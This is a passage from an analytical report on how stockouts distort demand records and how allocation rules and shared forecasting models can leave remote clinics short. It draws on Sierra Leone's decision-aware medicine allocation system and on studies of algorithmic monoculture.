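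Provincial planners had little chance of correcting these figures, because the reporting forms had no space for the number of days a centre had been out of stock, and districts combined their centres' figures before passing them on. Even the measured stockout rate depended on the source. Stock cards, which staff updated throughout the month, showed that an average of 59% of centres ran out in a given month. Laboratory and pharmacy forms, which recorded the stock on a single date, showed 17%.

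Busier centres tended to be worse affected. For every ten additional tests a centre used per month, its unrecorded demand was about nine percentage points higher as a share of recorded use. With only 13 centres, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that censored demand isn't confined to small sites.

### Leaving out the weeks without stock

The simplest correction is to treat stockout weeks as missing data. Szabłowski (2026), in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*, did this in the winning entry to VN2, a competition in forecasting and ordering for grocery shops. The entry used a pooled model trained on three years of data for 599 combinations of shop and product. About 10.6% of the weeks were labelled out of stock, and sales in those weeks were always zero. Since 43% of all weeks had no sales, about a quarter of the zeros occurred when the product was out of stock, so they don't necessarily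 show a lack of demand.

Szabłowski removed weeks with stockouts from the sales history and filled the resulting gaps in the model's inputs with the median of the same series or, where necessary, of all series. His method cut the combined cost of shortages and excess stock by 13.2% compared with the competition's benchmark. That figure covers the whole method, including the ordering rule, so it doesn't show how much the treatment of stockouts contributed.

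The method also misses partial stockouts. Only weeks with zero sales had an out-of-stock label, so a week when a product sold out on Thursday would count as in stock, and its sales would still understate demand. Szabłowski leaves estimating hidden demand to future work. The competition also assumed unlimited supply and a fixed delivery time, neither of which a remote clinic can rely on.

Removing stockout weeks also creates a distribution shift. Stock tends to run out when demand is high, so the remaining weeks have lower demand than the weeks the model will have to forecast. Hasselback and colleagues expect their own estimate to be too low for this reason, especially as malaria is seasonal. Leung and colleagues reduced the problem by filling each gap with data from nearby dates instead of the whole year. But if a short outbreak emptied the shelves, this method would still fill the gap with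 ordinary demand from the surrounding weeks.

Removing whole products from a test set can make the test too easy. *InvEvolve (2026)* screened products before choosing its retail test set so that it wouldn't mistake frequent stockouts or very sporadic sales for low demand. It also adjusted the remaining sales for censoring, but doesn't claim to recover true demand perfectly. A method that does well on such a test may do worse at a clinic that often runs out of stock.

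### Estimating demand above the stock level

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for survival data, uses the stockout weeks instead of removing them. In an invented example, a clinic has 60 dressings in four weeks and 120 in another four.

| Stock | Recorded use in each of the four weeks |
|---|---|
| 60 | 50, 60, 60, 60 |
| 120 | 50, 90, 100, 110 |

A planner who treats recorded use as demand gets an average of 72.5. Leaving out the three stockout weeks raises the average to 80. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that demand in the stockout weeks was like demand in the three other weeks when it exceeded 60. Those three weeks averaged 100, so the method in effect assigns 100 to each stockout week. The overall average becomes 87.5, the same as in the four weeks when the clinic had plenty of stock.

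A forecasting model can apply the same idea during training. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control (2026)* sets out the standard method. Training scores the model on the probability it gave to the exact quantity used if the week had no stockout, or to any demand above the stock level if it did. The model can then account for season or local population size, but if stock was never high, its estimate of peak demand comes mostly from its assumptions.

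The Kaplan–Meier estimate is reliable only if stock levels are unrelated to demand after the planner adjusts for anything in the records that affects both. If the clinic had 120 dressings because a nurse expected a busy week, the stockout weeks were probably quieter than the estimate implies. If it had only 60 because floods had closed the road and caused more injuries, the stockout weeks were probably busier than the estimate implies.

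*The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) measures how much this assumption can matter. In its example, demand for an item is always zero or one. The log shows no demand in 20% of periods, demand for one unit in another 20%, and no stock in the remaining 60%. The odds of zero demand are therefore even in the periods with stock. If they could be up to 11 times higher or lower in the hidden periods, the overall probability of zero demand could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. With the example's costs, it is best to order if that probability is 25% and not to order if it is 75%. A longer log wouldn't narrow the range, because the example already treats the logged proportions as exact.

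A factor of 11 is a large allowance, and a planner who knows how staff set stock levels could justify a smaller one. A factor of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the order that minimizes the largest possible extra cost across all the demand patterns that fit the log.

No correction can recover demand above the highest stock level the site has ever had. If the remote region always receives 60 units and uses them all, its record is the same whether it needs 60 or 100. A planner who splits the difference and sends 80 will be wrong by 20 units either way. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control (2026)* proves the general result: if stock never exceeded a level λ and demand could be as high as M, then for any rule there is a demand pattern that costs at least

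½ × min(h, p) × (M − λ)

more than the best order, on average, where h is the cost of a spare unit and p is the cost of a missing one. The number of records doesn't appear in the formula.

The planner can get the missing information by sending more stock. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated the worst-case extra cost of ordering by the Kaplan–Meier method with 50 past observations, all from the same limited stock level. Replacing one of them with an observation from a period with enough stock for any possible demand reduced that cost by about 23.5%. Replacing five reduced it by about 61%. A planner who treated sales as demand gained much less, because the effect of the well-stocked periods faded as records from periods with limited stock accumulated.

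For a clinic with weekly deliveries, this would mean about five very large deliveries a year. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into an algorithm that deliberately orders too much to learn about demand. But Kumar and Mouchtaki's result assumes that demand follows the same pattern in every period. If all five large deliveries came in the dry season, they would reveal little about demand in malaria season. Large deliveries also need storage space, may expire before use, and aren't possible when the whole network is short of stock.

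### Records that are missing or wrong

These corrections depend on accurate stock records, which many clinics don't have. *Inventory management performance for family planning, maternal and child health medicines* covers 23 facilities in western Ethiopia that should have submitted 138 supply reports in a year. They submitted 116, or 84%. Of those, 41% were on time, 63% were complete and 59% were accurate.

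Lack of staff time is a common explanation for poor stock records. A pharmacy worker interviewed for *Practices of anti-malaria pharmaceuticals inventory control system and associated challenges* said that every malaria medicine had a stock card but that staff hadn't updated the cards because of their workload. Staff gave similar reasons in *Inventory management performance of essential medicines in public health facilities*, where the average accuracy of the cards was 78.3%.

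If an outbreak leaves clinic staff too busy to report, records go missing just when demand is highest. Suppose a clinic uses 20 boxes of a medicine in each of eight ordinary weeks and 60 in each of two outbreak weeks, an average of 28. If the outbreak weeks go unreported, the average of the remaining records is 20, which is 29% too low. If the reporting software fills the blanks with zeros, the average falls to 16, which is 43% too low. Default zeros are therefore worse than blanks, and they also hide that reports are missing.

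The guess that remote sites keep the worst records is hard to test because the Ethiopian studies compare hospitals with health centres, not rural facilities with urban ones. Two of them found less accurate records in hospitals. For malaria medicines, stock cards matched the physical count 53% of the time in hospitals and 60% in health centres, although the sample included only two hospitals. For HIV medicines, *Performance of antiretroviral drugs supply chain management and related challenges* found an average discrepancy of 15.8% in hospitals and 11.3% in health centres. In Nepal, almost all the health posts used paper registers, while hospitals also had computers. Relying on paper could delay reports from remote areas, but it doesn't show that their figures are less accurate.

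Poor records also affect research on shortages. Leung and colleagues could estimate demand from only 17 of their 145 clinics, because the others had less than nine months of data. Hasselback and colleagues chose health centres with a history of reliable reporting. Clinics with worse records may have larger shortages, but neither study can show whether they do.

### Forecasts of antimicrobial resistance

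Missing records can also weaken the disease forecasts that hospitals may use to decide which medicines to stock. *Forecasting Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance Trends Using Machine Learning* (Turja, 2026) used World Health Organization surveillance data from 44 countries, covering 2021 to 2023, to forecast the percentage of infections that would resist particular antibiotics a year later. The table shows the mean error of a pooled XGBoost model on the 2023 data.

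| WHO region | Countries | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 20 | 3.65 |
| Western Pacific | 4 | 6.04 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 11 | 7.68 |
| Africa | 6 | 8.13 |
| South-East Asia | 3 | 8.61 |

These figures predate a correction in September 2026, when Turja reported several faults in the model's inputs. In 8.7% of the test rows, for instance, the input for the previous year's resistance was the figure the model was supposed to predict. On the corrected data, XGBoost's overall error was 6.55 points, significantly worse than the 5.79 points from repeating the previous year's figure. The correction doesn't include new regional figures, so the size of the regional gap is uncertain.

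Turja links the gap to surveillance because countries with more observations tended to have lower errors. That is plausible, but the number of countries in a region doesn't predict its error very well. The Western Pacific, with four countries, had a lower error than the Eastern Mediterranean, with eleven. South-East Asia had only three, so one unusual country could account for much of its result. Resistance may also change faster in some regions, or the mix of bacteria and antibiotics may be harder to forecast.

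Countries with well-equipped laboratories are more likely to take part in the surveillance system, and the test data included no countries from the Americas. The model's error in places with little or no surveillance is therefore unknown. After the correction, XGBoost and similar models kept an advantage only for the 13% of series with no observation from the previous year. Planners can't reuse last year's figure for those series, so a pooled model may still be worth using there.

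## How allocation rules turn forecast errors into local shortages

A forecast error causes a shortage only when someone ships goods according to the forecast. An allocation rule determines how much each place receives when the places may need more than the depot has. In the two-region example, the depot sent each region the amount forecast for it, so the remote region had a fill rate of 60% while the national rate was 98% and 40 units stayed at the depot. Another rule could have sent the remote region some of those 40 units, or left it with even less.

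### Minimising expected unmet demand

Sierra Leone's National Medical Supplies Agency has used a machine-learning system since 2023 to divide free medicines among public health facilities. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, explain how it works. For each product, the system solves

minimise E[ Σᵣ max(Dᵣ − Sᵣ − xᵣ, 0) ]

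subject to xᵣ ≥ 0 for every place, and Σᵣ xᵣ ≤ B.

Here Dᵣ is demand at place r, Sᵣ is the stock already there, xᵣ is the number of units to send there and B is the number the depot has. The term max(…, 0) counts a surplus as zero, so spare units in one place can't cancel out a shortage in another. Σ adds up the shortages, and E averages the total over the possible levels of demand.

If the planner enters a single figure for demand, such as the forecast of 60, expected unmet demand in the remote region falls to zero once the region has 60 units. Sending the other 40 would not reduce expected unmet demand further, so the optimiser can leave them in the depot.

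Given a range of possible demands, an extra unit is worth the probability that the place receiving it will need it. Suppose a clinic with 60 units is equally likely to need 40, 60 or 110, and a hospital with 490 is equally likely to need 480, 500 or 520. The clinic would use another unit in one case out of three and the hospital in two, so the next unit should go to the hospital. Allocating each unit this way until the stock runs out leaves about the same probability of a shortage at every place that received some.

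Equal probabilities of a shortage don't mean equal fill rates. Chung and colleagues work out the best allocation when demand is normally distributed with the same spread everywhere:

xᵣ = μᵣ − Sᵣ + (B − Σ(μ − S)) / N

where μᵣ is the average forecast for place r, N is the number of places that receive stock, and the sum covers those places. Each place gets its forecast need, plus or minus an equal number of units.

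An equal cut in units takes a much larger share of a small region's supply. Suppose the forecasts are correct at 1,900 units for the city and 100 for the remote region, but the depot has only 1,940. An equal cut takes 30 units from each, which leaves the city with 98% of its expected need and the remote region with 70%. If the spread of demand were proportional to its average, the city would lose 57 units and the remote region three, and both would get 97%. Demand at small sites usually varies more relative to its average, so the result is likely to fall between these two cases. Chung and colleagues use the equal-spread formula only to derive training weights, and the live system estimates a separate spread for each facility and product.

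Under the formula, a forecast error affects almost only the facility whose forecast was wrong. If the forecast for one of 1,000 facilities is 40 units too low, that facility receives 39.96 units too few, and each of the others receives 0.04 units too many, which is too small a benefit to notice.

An error in a large region's forecast can also cause a shortage in a small region. Suppose the depot has 2,000 units, the remote forecast is a correct 100, and the city forecast is 1,919, 1% more than the 1,900 it needs. The forecasts exceed the stock by 19 units, so the formula takes 9.5 from each region. The city still gets more than it needs, while the remote region is 9.5% short.

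A realistic range can partly make up for a low forecast. In the original example, the remote forecast is 60 and the depot has 40 units to spare. Equal spreads would give each region 20 more units, raising the remote region's fill rate from 60% to 80%. If the model instead assumed a spread proportional to each forecast, the remote region would gain only one unit, because its low forecast would also make its demand look more certain.

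### Five objectives compared

Operators can choose other objectives, and the choice matters most when stock is short. In another invented example, a depot has 500 units, a hospital needs 500 and ten clinics need 50 each. The planner knows these needs exactly and considers three plans: supply the hospital first, supply the clinics first, or give every site half of what it needs.

| Measure | Hospital first | Clinics first | Half for everyone |
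|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Unmet demand | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Sites that run out | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Lowest fill rate | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Unmet demand, with hospital units counted twice | 500 | 1,000 | 750 |

Throughput and total unmet demand are the same under all three plans, so the choice between them often depends on transport cost. One delivery to the hospital costs less than ten deliveries to clinics. A plan chosen this way could send nothing to a remote region without worsening either total.

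When lorries and drivers are scarce, maximising throughput favours large orders close to the depot. A driver who can make four city deliveries or one remote delivery in a day moves four times as much by staying in the city. Throughput also counts goods that nobody needed, so an operator can easily inflate it by overfilling a busy site, moving the same pallet through two warehouses or giving priority to cheap, bulky products.

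A rule that minimises total unmet demand does not reward surplus deliveries, but when demand is uncertain it favours places where demand is frequent. Suppose one vial of an emergency medicine is available. A remote clinic has a 10% chance of needing it before the next delivery, while a city hospital has a 50% chance of needing one more vial than it has. The rule sends the vial to the hospital. That is the better choice if the two patients would be equally ill and equally able to reach help, but the remote patient may have nowhere else to go.

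Measured unmet demand also depends on how the operator estimates demand. If it uses requests, a site can get more stock by asking for more than it needs. If it uses past consumption, it misses part of the shortage, because consumption records omit demand that the available stock couldn't meet (censored demand).

Minimising the number of stockouts favours small sites, since a clinic's stockout counts as much as a hospital's. Chung and colleagues point out that the best plan by this measure may be to send nothing to a few busy facilities and keep all the others well stocked. Supplying the clinics first does this, leaving one stockout and 500 unmet units. A site can also avoid recording a stockout by keeping its last box on the shelf while patients go without.

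A minimum fill rate protects small regions more directly. If the depot in the two-region example has 1,900 units for a need of 2,000, it can guarantee each region at most 95% of its need, which is 1,805 units for the city and 95 for the remote region. Total unmet demand is 100 units, the same as if the remote region received nothing, so the guarantee does not increase the total shortage in this case, although it may raise transport costs.

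A minimum fill rate is weak because the planner has to apply it to a forecast. If a remote region needs 100 units but its forecast is 60, a 95% guarantee secures only 57. An operator can also meet the target by merging a remote district with a well-supplied town and reporting their joint fill rate. Maximising the lowest fill rate has the same problem as group distributionally robust optimisation. If floods cut off one region completely, its fill rate stays at zero whatever the planner does, so every way of supplying the other regions scores the same.

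The planner can also multiply each place's unmet demand by a weight for clinical need. In the emergency medicine example, any weight above five on the remote patient would send the vial to the clinic. Because the weights favour urgent orders, staff have a reason to mark routine orders as urgent. Once most orders are marked urgent, the weights no longer distinguish between them. And if the planner treats a forecast of 60 units as certain, it will not send a 61st, however high the weight.

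A sensible rule for hospital goods would set a minimum fill rate for each region and allocate the remaining stock by clinical weights. Both parts still need a demand estimate based on more than what the region received in the past.

### Rural mail in the United States

A network can also disadvantage remote places without any forecast error. The US Postal Service planned to run fewer lorry trips between post offices and regional processing centres. Post offices more than 50 miles from a centre would lose their evening collection, so mail posted there would wait until the next day. In a January 2025 advisory opinion, the US Postal Regulatory Commission warned that this would harm service in rural areas.

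The rural delay came from routes and collection times that people chose, not from a model trained on past records. But a national average can hide it in the same way. If 5% of letters came from the affected post offices and each waited one extra day, the average delivery time would rise by only 0.05 days, or just over an hour.

### Sierra Leone's old spreadsheet

Sierra Leone introduced free health care for pregnant women and children under five in 2010. International donors supply most of the medicines. The agency distributes them once a quarter, so a clinic that receives too little may have to wait three months for more.

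Under the old method, each facility requested stock based on its average consumption over the previous three months. The agency typically set aside 70% of the national stock for district stores, which supplied clinics and health posts, and 15% each for district hospitals and hospitals in the Western Area, which includes the capital. It then divided the 70% among 16 districts based on the type of product and each district's population, poverty and requests. District staff then divided their share among local facilities.

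An Excel tool did most of the calculations. As in the Zambian malaria programme, a three-month average lagged behind the seasons, and officials often used outdated records because deadlines were tight. District pharmacists made large manual changes because they thought the tool didn't reflect what their facilities needed.

Agency officials estimated that about 42% of facility requests went unfilled. Lack of stock was only one reason. In Tonkolili district in early 2022, 10% of the facilities with earlier stockouts were still short, while 22% of those with stock had more than they needed. An earlier project had tried to digitise supply records so that facilities could restock more often, but after about five years it had reached only about 8% of facilities by 2023.

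### A pooled model with a population estimate

The new system forecasts demand with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One forest covers medicines and another covers medical supplies and equipment. Each pools the records of all facilities and all products of its type. Its inputs include recent consumption, the month, the product, and the facility's type and location.

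Pooling was necessary because each combination of facility and product had at most 37 monthly records when the team trained the model for its first live allocation. Many were unusable. The team removed records in which the stock balance didn't add up or every entry was zero, as well as the highest and lowest 5% of values. Cutting the highest values removes typing errors but may also remove the peak of a real outbreak.

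The team also left out months with stockouts, which made the remaining records less representative. Poorer areas tended to have more missing data, so a model trained only on the usable records would fit best in areas with more complete data. To counter this, the team added a catalytic prior, which is a set of artificial records generated by a simpler model. These records pull the main model towards a stable estimate where real data are scarce.

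The simpler model multiplies three numbers: the population a facility serves, the share of women and children in that population, and the average demand per person in that group. If a clinic serves 2,000 people, 400 of whom (20%) are women and children who need an average of 0.25 units each per quarter, the estimate is 100 units per quarter.

Sierra Leone has no official count of the people each facility serves. The researchers used satellite images to find areas of likely human activity, estimated travel times to each facility, and defined a facility's catchment as the area from which it was the quickest to reach. They then used a population map with squares 100 metres wide and took the share of women and children from the 2015 census.

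The model trains on a weighted mix of real and artificial records, with one artificial record for each facility and period. Suppose two clinics both have an average recorded demand of 60 and a population estimate of 100. One has 37 usable records and the other has ten, and both have 37 artificial records that each count for a quarter of a real one. The weighted average is 68 for the clinic with 37 usable records and 79 for the clinic with ten. A random forest doesn't calculate a single average, but the artificial records also pull its predictions toward the population estimate.

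The population estimate uses average demand per person from past records, so it will be too low everywhere if those records miss demand across the country. It may also be too high for a small clinic that people avoid. In *Behind the Paper*, a member of the research team recalls field visits to small clinics that were often unreliable or closed, so patients travelled to larger facilities in an emergency.

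### Decision-aware learning

Forecasting models are ordinarily trained to reduce errors wherever they occur, but some errors don't affect which facilities run short. A facility with a year's supply on its shelves needs no delivery whether the forecast is 50 units or 70. Decision-aware learning gives more weight to errors that affect the allocation.

*Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the project, explains the idea with two kinds of facility. Wealthier facilities already have plenty of stock, while poorer ones have little stock and a different pattern of demand. As in the dressings example, a single straight line fitted to both will be wrong for both. If training gives little weight to the wealthier facilities, the line moves closer to the data from the poorer ones, where a better forecast can prevent a shortage.

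To calculate the weights, the researchers ask how much unmet demand would change if a forecast changed slightly. A forecast affects unmet demand only through the number of units the optimiser sends. The weight is therefore the change in the shipment per unit of forecast, multiplied by the change in unmet demand per unit shipped. For Sierra Leone, this leads to an approximate rule:

minimise Σ (1[x* ≤ D − S] + c) × |forecast − D|

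Here x* is a provisional shipment, D is recorded demand and S is the stock already at the facility. The term 1[…] equals one if the shipment is no more than the facility needs, and zero otherwise. The constant c gives every record some weight. The team then replaced the absolute error with the squared error, which is faster to compute.

The calculation uses shipments, which have to be worked out before there is a final forecast. The team therefore trains an ordinary model first and runs the optimiser on its forecasts. They then identify the facilities likely to run short and retrain the model with the new weights. Many other decision-aware methods solve the allocation problem again at every training step, which the team found too slow for more than a thousand facilities.

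In the same example, setting c to 0.1 gives remote records a weight of 1.1 and city records a weight of 0.1, which raises the slope from 1.10 to 1.73. The remote forecast is now 42% too low instead of 63%, but the city forecast is 73% too high. The city error is harmless if the city clinics already have so much stock that they need no delivery. But if they draw on the same limited stock as the remote clinics, the higher city forecast could cancel much of the remote clinics' gain.

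The weights also depend on recorded demand. If a clinic's records don't show its shortages, it could appear well supplied, and the method might give it a low weight when it needs a high one.

### Tests on past data

Before the launch, the team compared the system with several alternatives on historical data that hadn't been used for training. They assumed tight supply, with stock at the 25th percentile of past quarters. The table shows how much lower unmet demand was with the full system than with each alternative.

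| Alternative | Reduction in unmet demand |
|---|---|
| Same system with ordinary training | 5% |
| Stock shared out by population | 27% |
| Separate demand estimate for each facility and product | 82% |
| Three-month average with the same type of optimiser | 88% |
| Old Excel tool | 98% |

Decision-aware learning made a fairly small difference here. The 2022 paper reported reductions of up to an order of magnitude for some medicines, but it tested only eight products over one month. In its comparison of ten facilities with low allocations and ten with high ones, decision-aware learning reduced unmet demand from 17% to 11% in the low-allocation group and from 18% to 13% in the high-allocation group, so the benefit wasn't limited to large sites.

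By these figures, sharing stock by population would have left only about a sixth as much unmet demand as using the three-month average. For a region with poor records, a reasonable population count may therefore be more useful than a complex analysis of its past orders. None of the comparisons removed only the catalytic prior, so its own contribution is unknown.

The team used recorded consumption as a stand-in for total demand in these tests. The 98% reduction therefore includes only shortages that could be detected from those records, and it excludes patients who left without medicine.

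### The trial in five districts

The government first used the system to allocate stock for the second quarter of 2023. It selected five of the 16 districts under a randomised schedule: Tonkolili, Falaba, Karene, Kono and Pujehun. Officials set the amounts for the other 11 districts by the usual procedure and used the system to divide the remaining stock among facilities in the five.

For each product, the optimiser sampled many possible demand levels for every facility and found the allocation with the lowest average unmet demand. It then matched shipments to warehouses. Stock close to expiry went first to larger facilities, which were more likely to use it in time. Planners could override the results but mostly followed them. The average normalised difference between the recommended and actual allocations ranged from zero in Tonkolili to 0.109 in Pujehun.

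Nobody records how many patients leave without medicine, so the researchers measured consumption. Consumption and unmet demand add up to total demand. If the new system doesn't change demand and staff don't waste medicine, a rise in consumption means an equal fall in unmet demand.

The main analysis covers 312 facilities in the five districts and 746 in the other 11, over five quarters. It uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the treated facilities with the change in a weighted average of the others. The method chooses weights that give both groups a similar trend before the new system arrived. Suppose consumption rose from 100 to 125 in the treated facilities and from 100 to 105 in the weighted average. The estimated effect would be 20 units, or 19% of the 105 that the treated facilities would otherwise have used.

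The actual estimate was also 19%. The paper's text reports p < 0.01, but its results table reports p < 0.05. The table appears to be right, because its estimate of 0.116 and standard error of 0.046 imply a p-value of about 0.012.

Other analyses gave similar results. The estimated increase was 21% in both an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison and a comparison of facilities within 15 kilometres of a district border. It was 18% when products allocated by the system were compared with products that were not, and it ranged from 15% to 27% across three methods of filling in missing consumption data.

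Missing data were a serious concern because some products had hardly any records. After the launch, 68% of records for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin were missing in the comparison districts, against 22% in the treated districts. The researchers found no overall effect of the system on missing data, and the increase was still 18% when they included only products without such an imbalance.

The estimate may be less certain than its standard error suggests, because the government assigned the system to districts but the analysis treats individual facilities as its units. With only five treated districts, an unusual event in one could strongly affect the result. The treated districts also received the stock left after the other districts got their share. If that remainder was unusually large, consumption could have risen even under the old method.

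The 19% increase is substantial but much smaller than the tests on past data might suggest. If 42% of demand had gone unmet and the system had eliminated 98% of that shortage, consumption would have risen by about 71%. This comparison is rough because the 42% refers to requests, and facilities may request more or less than they need. Still, a planner shouldn't expect a test on historical records to predict the size of the benefit in practice.

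The government extended the system to the whole country in the third quarter of 2023. It runs on a server that costs $30 a month. In the fourth quarter, there was no allocation because donors had supplied too little stock, a problem that better forecasts couldn't solve.

### Which facilities gained

The average increase hides large differences between facilities.

| Facilities | Share of sample | Estimated change in consumption | Statistically significant |
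|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +19% | Yes |
| Larger: hospitals and community health centres | 20% | +36% | Yes |
| Smaller: health posts | 80% | +10% | No |
| Rural: over a quarter of a mile from a town | 92% | +19% | Yes |
| Urban | 8% | +24% | No |
| At least one earlier stockout | 77% | +32% | Yes |

Larger facilities make up a fifth of the sample but probably account for about 64% of the measured gain, if the treated districts had the same mix of facilities as the whole sample. This is partly because the researchers scaled consumption by how much it varies across all facilities. An extra 20 tablets therefore count the same at a health post as at a hospital, even if they double the post's consumption.

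Smaller facilities may have gained, even though their estimated gain isn't statistically significant. The estimate and its standard error are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 24%. The gap between larger and smaller facilities is also uncertain, because the estimate for the larger ones is imprecise.

ETV Bharat's *How Low-Cost AI Is Transforming Healthcare Logistics* (2026) attributes the 32% increase to facilities serving poorer, more remote populations with chronic stockouts. Chung and colleagues define this group as facilities with at least one recorded stockout between 2020 and the quarter before the launch, which covers more than three-quarters of the sample. The rural estimate is better evidence on remoteness, and it is the same as the overall estimate. But 92% of the sample counts as rural, so we can learn little from it about the most isolated clinics.

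The estimated fall in stockouts was 4.6%, which wasn't statistically significant. Chung and colleagues expected this because the system minimises unmet units, which can fall without a fall in stockouts. A hospital that needs 500 units and receives 400 instead of 300 serves more patients but still runs out.

The larger gain at hospitals and health centres was partly intentional. The agency gives priority to larger facilities because more patients rely on them. During one field visit, the researchers found a small health post closed for two days in a row, when more medicine would have done little for its patients.

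But low use at a small post may also result from earlier shortages. Health workers in Nepal described patients who stopped coming when medicines ran out, and a model trained on later consumption could underestimate need as a result. The agency could test this by keeping a few small posts reliably staffed and well stocked for several quarters and seeing whether patients return. Until then, it may not know whether low allocations to these posts are a sensible use of scarce medicine or are prolonging the shortages that drove patients away.

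## What changes when freight and hospital supply use the same model

A hospital that receives too little stock can often make up the difference with an emergency delivery. In the two-region example, a lorry with free space could deliver the remote region's 40 missing units from the depot a day late.

Emergency deliveries of medicine work only if the freight company has a lorry to send. Suppose a mine reopens near a remote hospital and the local population grows by a third. The hospital needs more medicine, and shops and households need more deliveries. A model that forecasts demand for both services from last year's records will order too little medicine and book too few lorries. The emergency boxes then compete with delayed freight for space on the lorries.

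The errors won't always coincide like this. Demand for pallets and demand for blood can rise and fall separately, and if the model forecasts too much freight in a week when the hospital runs short, a spare lorry is available. The extra harm from sharing a model depends on how often both forecasts are too low in the same region at the same time.

### How often both services fail

Let p be the probability that hospital supply falls short in a region in a given week, and q the probability that freight does. If ρ is the correlation between the two failures, the probability that both fail is

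P(both) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If each service fails 5% of the time, this is 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ.

| Correlation between failures | Both fail | Average interval | At least one fails | Chance that freight fails when hospital supply does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 400 weeks | 9.75% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 32 weeks | 6.9% | 62% |
| 1 (always together) | 5% | 20 weeks | 5% | 100% |

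Each service still fails 5% of the time in every row, so a manager who monitors them separately would notice no difference. But at a correlation of 0.6, the hospital loses its backup more than once a year instead of about once every eight years.

A shared model could make up for this by being more accurate. At a correlation of 0.6, each service's failure rate would have to fall twelvefold, from 5% to 0.42%, to bring joint failures back to 0.25%. However, separate models are unlikely to be independent. If their failures had a correlation of 0.4, both services would fail together 2.15% of the time, and a shared model would match that by cutting each service's failure rate to 3.5%. The case against sharing is therefore much weaker if separate models would make similar mistakes anyway.

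Most studies report the correlation between forecast errors. This correlation can't be used directly in the formula because only the largest errors count as failures. If the errors follow a joint normal distribution, both services fail at the same time about 3.2% of the time when the error correlation is 0.9, and about 1.6% when it is 0.6. Real errors may coincide more often than this in extreme weeks.

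### Shared models, data, suppliers and objectives

Two organisations can make the same mistake without using the same model.

| What they share | How both can fail in one region | What could separate the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same parameters are wrong for the region | A model with a different structure |
| Data | Both models learn from records that omit local demand | Another source, such as a population count |
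| Supplier | A faulty update or default setting reaches both | Software from another supplier |
| Objective | Both models neglect the region because it adds little to the total | Regional targets or weights |

Writers on algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, don't always separate these causes. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) includes reliance on similar datasets in its definition. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which is about hiring, notes that a supplier can customise its algorithm for each client, so clients with the same supplier don't always use the same model. It adds that hiring managers with the same social biases can wrongly reject similar people even when no algorithm is involved.

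The retail study by Nie and colleagues shows that a shared objective can give very different models the same bias. XGBoost and the transformer both forecast far too little for highly variable products when trained with absolute error, but they had opposite biases when trained with squared error.

The best evidence on shared data comes from COVID-19 forecasting. Many research teams sent forecasts to a hub run with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and most relied on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of selected models that forecast cases. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the correlation within clusters was 0.82. Dudley and Eisenberg attribute these correlations to similar methods as well as similar data, and their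 figures can't separate the two.

### How sharing can do harm without a shock or a defect

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator, which ranks candidates independently of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

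If both firms use the same algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it could take that evaluator's first choice whenever the two rankings put different candidates at the top. In many ranking models, that candidate is better on average than the algorithm's second choice. The second firm also does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because a stronger candidate is then more likely to be left.

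Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under these two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally choose, even though they would hire better people in total with their own evaluators. This can happen without a fault in the algorithm or any unusual event. It doesn't happen with every algorithm, because a perfect shared ranking would give the best possible result.

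The loss also has a limit. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the best possible total is at most twice what the firms achieve when each chooses for itself, as long as every ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. If rankings can break that condition without restriction, the loss has no limit. A supply model that consistently ranked a remote clinic's need below a city clinic's smaller need would break it.

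The theory applies to supply when organisations compete for something scarce. For example, a hospital and a freight company that use the same ranking of haulage firms may both try to book the same firm. The theory doesn't apply directly to demand forecasts, because a hospital's use of a forecast doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

Competition can also correct some of the agreement between models. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language models acting as shippers made extremely similar choices on the first day. Whether they kept agreeing depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded to those choices. When a clinic receives free medicines, no price rises as it runs short, so this correction may be weaker in hospital supply.

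Errors in quantities can do harm even without competition. If 100 clinics have independent forecast errors of about 10 units each, the total forecast is typically off by about 100 units. If every forecast is 10 units too low, the total is 1,000 units too low, which could empty the depot.

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, models this effect for five Moroccan cereal systems, using a penalty that grows with the square of the combined error. Spreading farms across three models cut the modelled loss by 11% to 42%, with the average loss of accuracy capped at 10%. The reduction fell to between 1% and 16% when the models' common errors had a correlation of 0.5, and disappeared at 0.95. Even with independent errors, the best mix kept 57% to 92% of farms on the most accurate model. Fertilizer advice is closer to supply than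 hiring is, but Belgaid assumed the correlations and the size of the penalty instead of measuring them.

### Evidence from systems already in use

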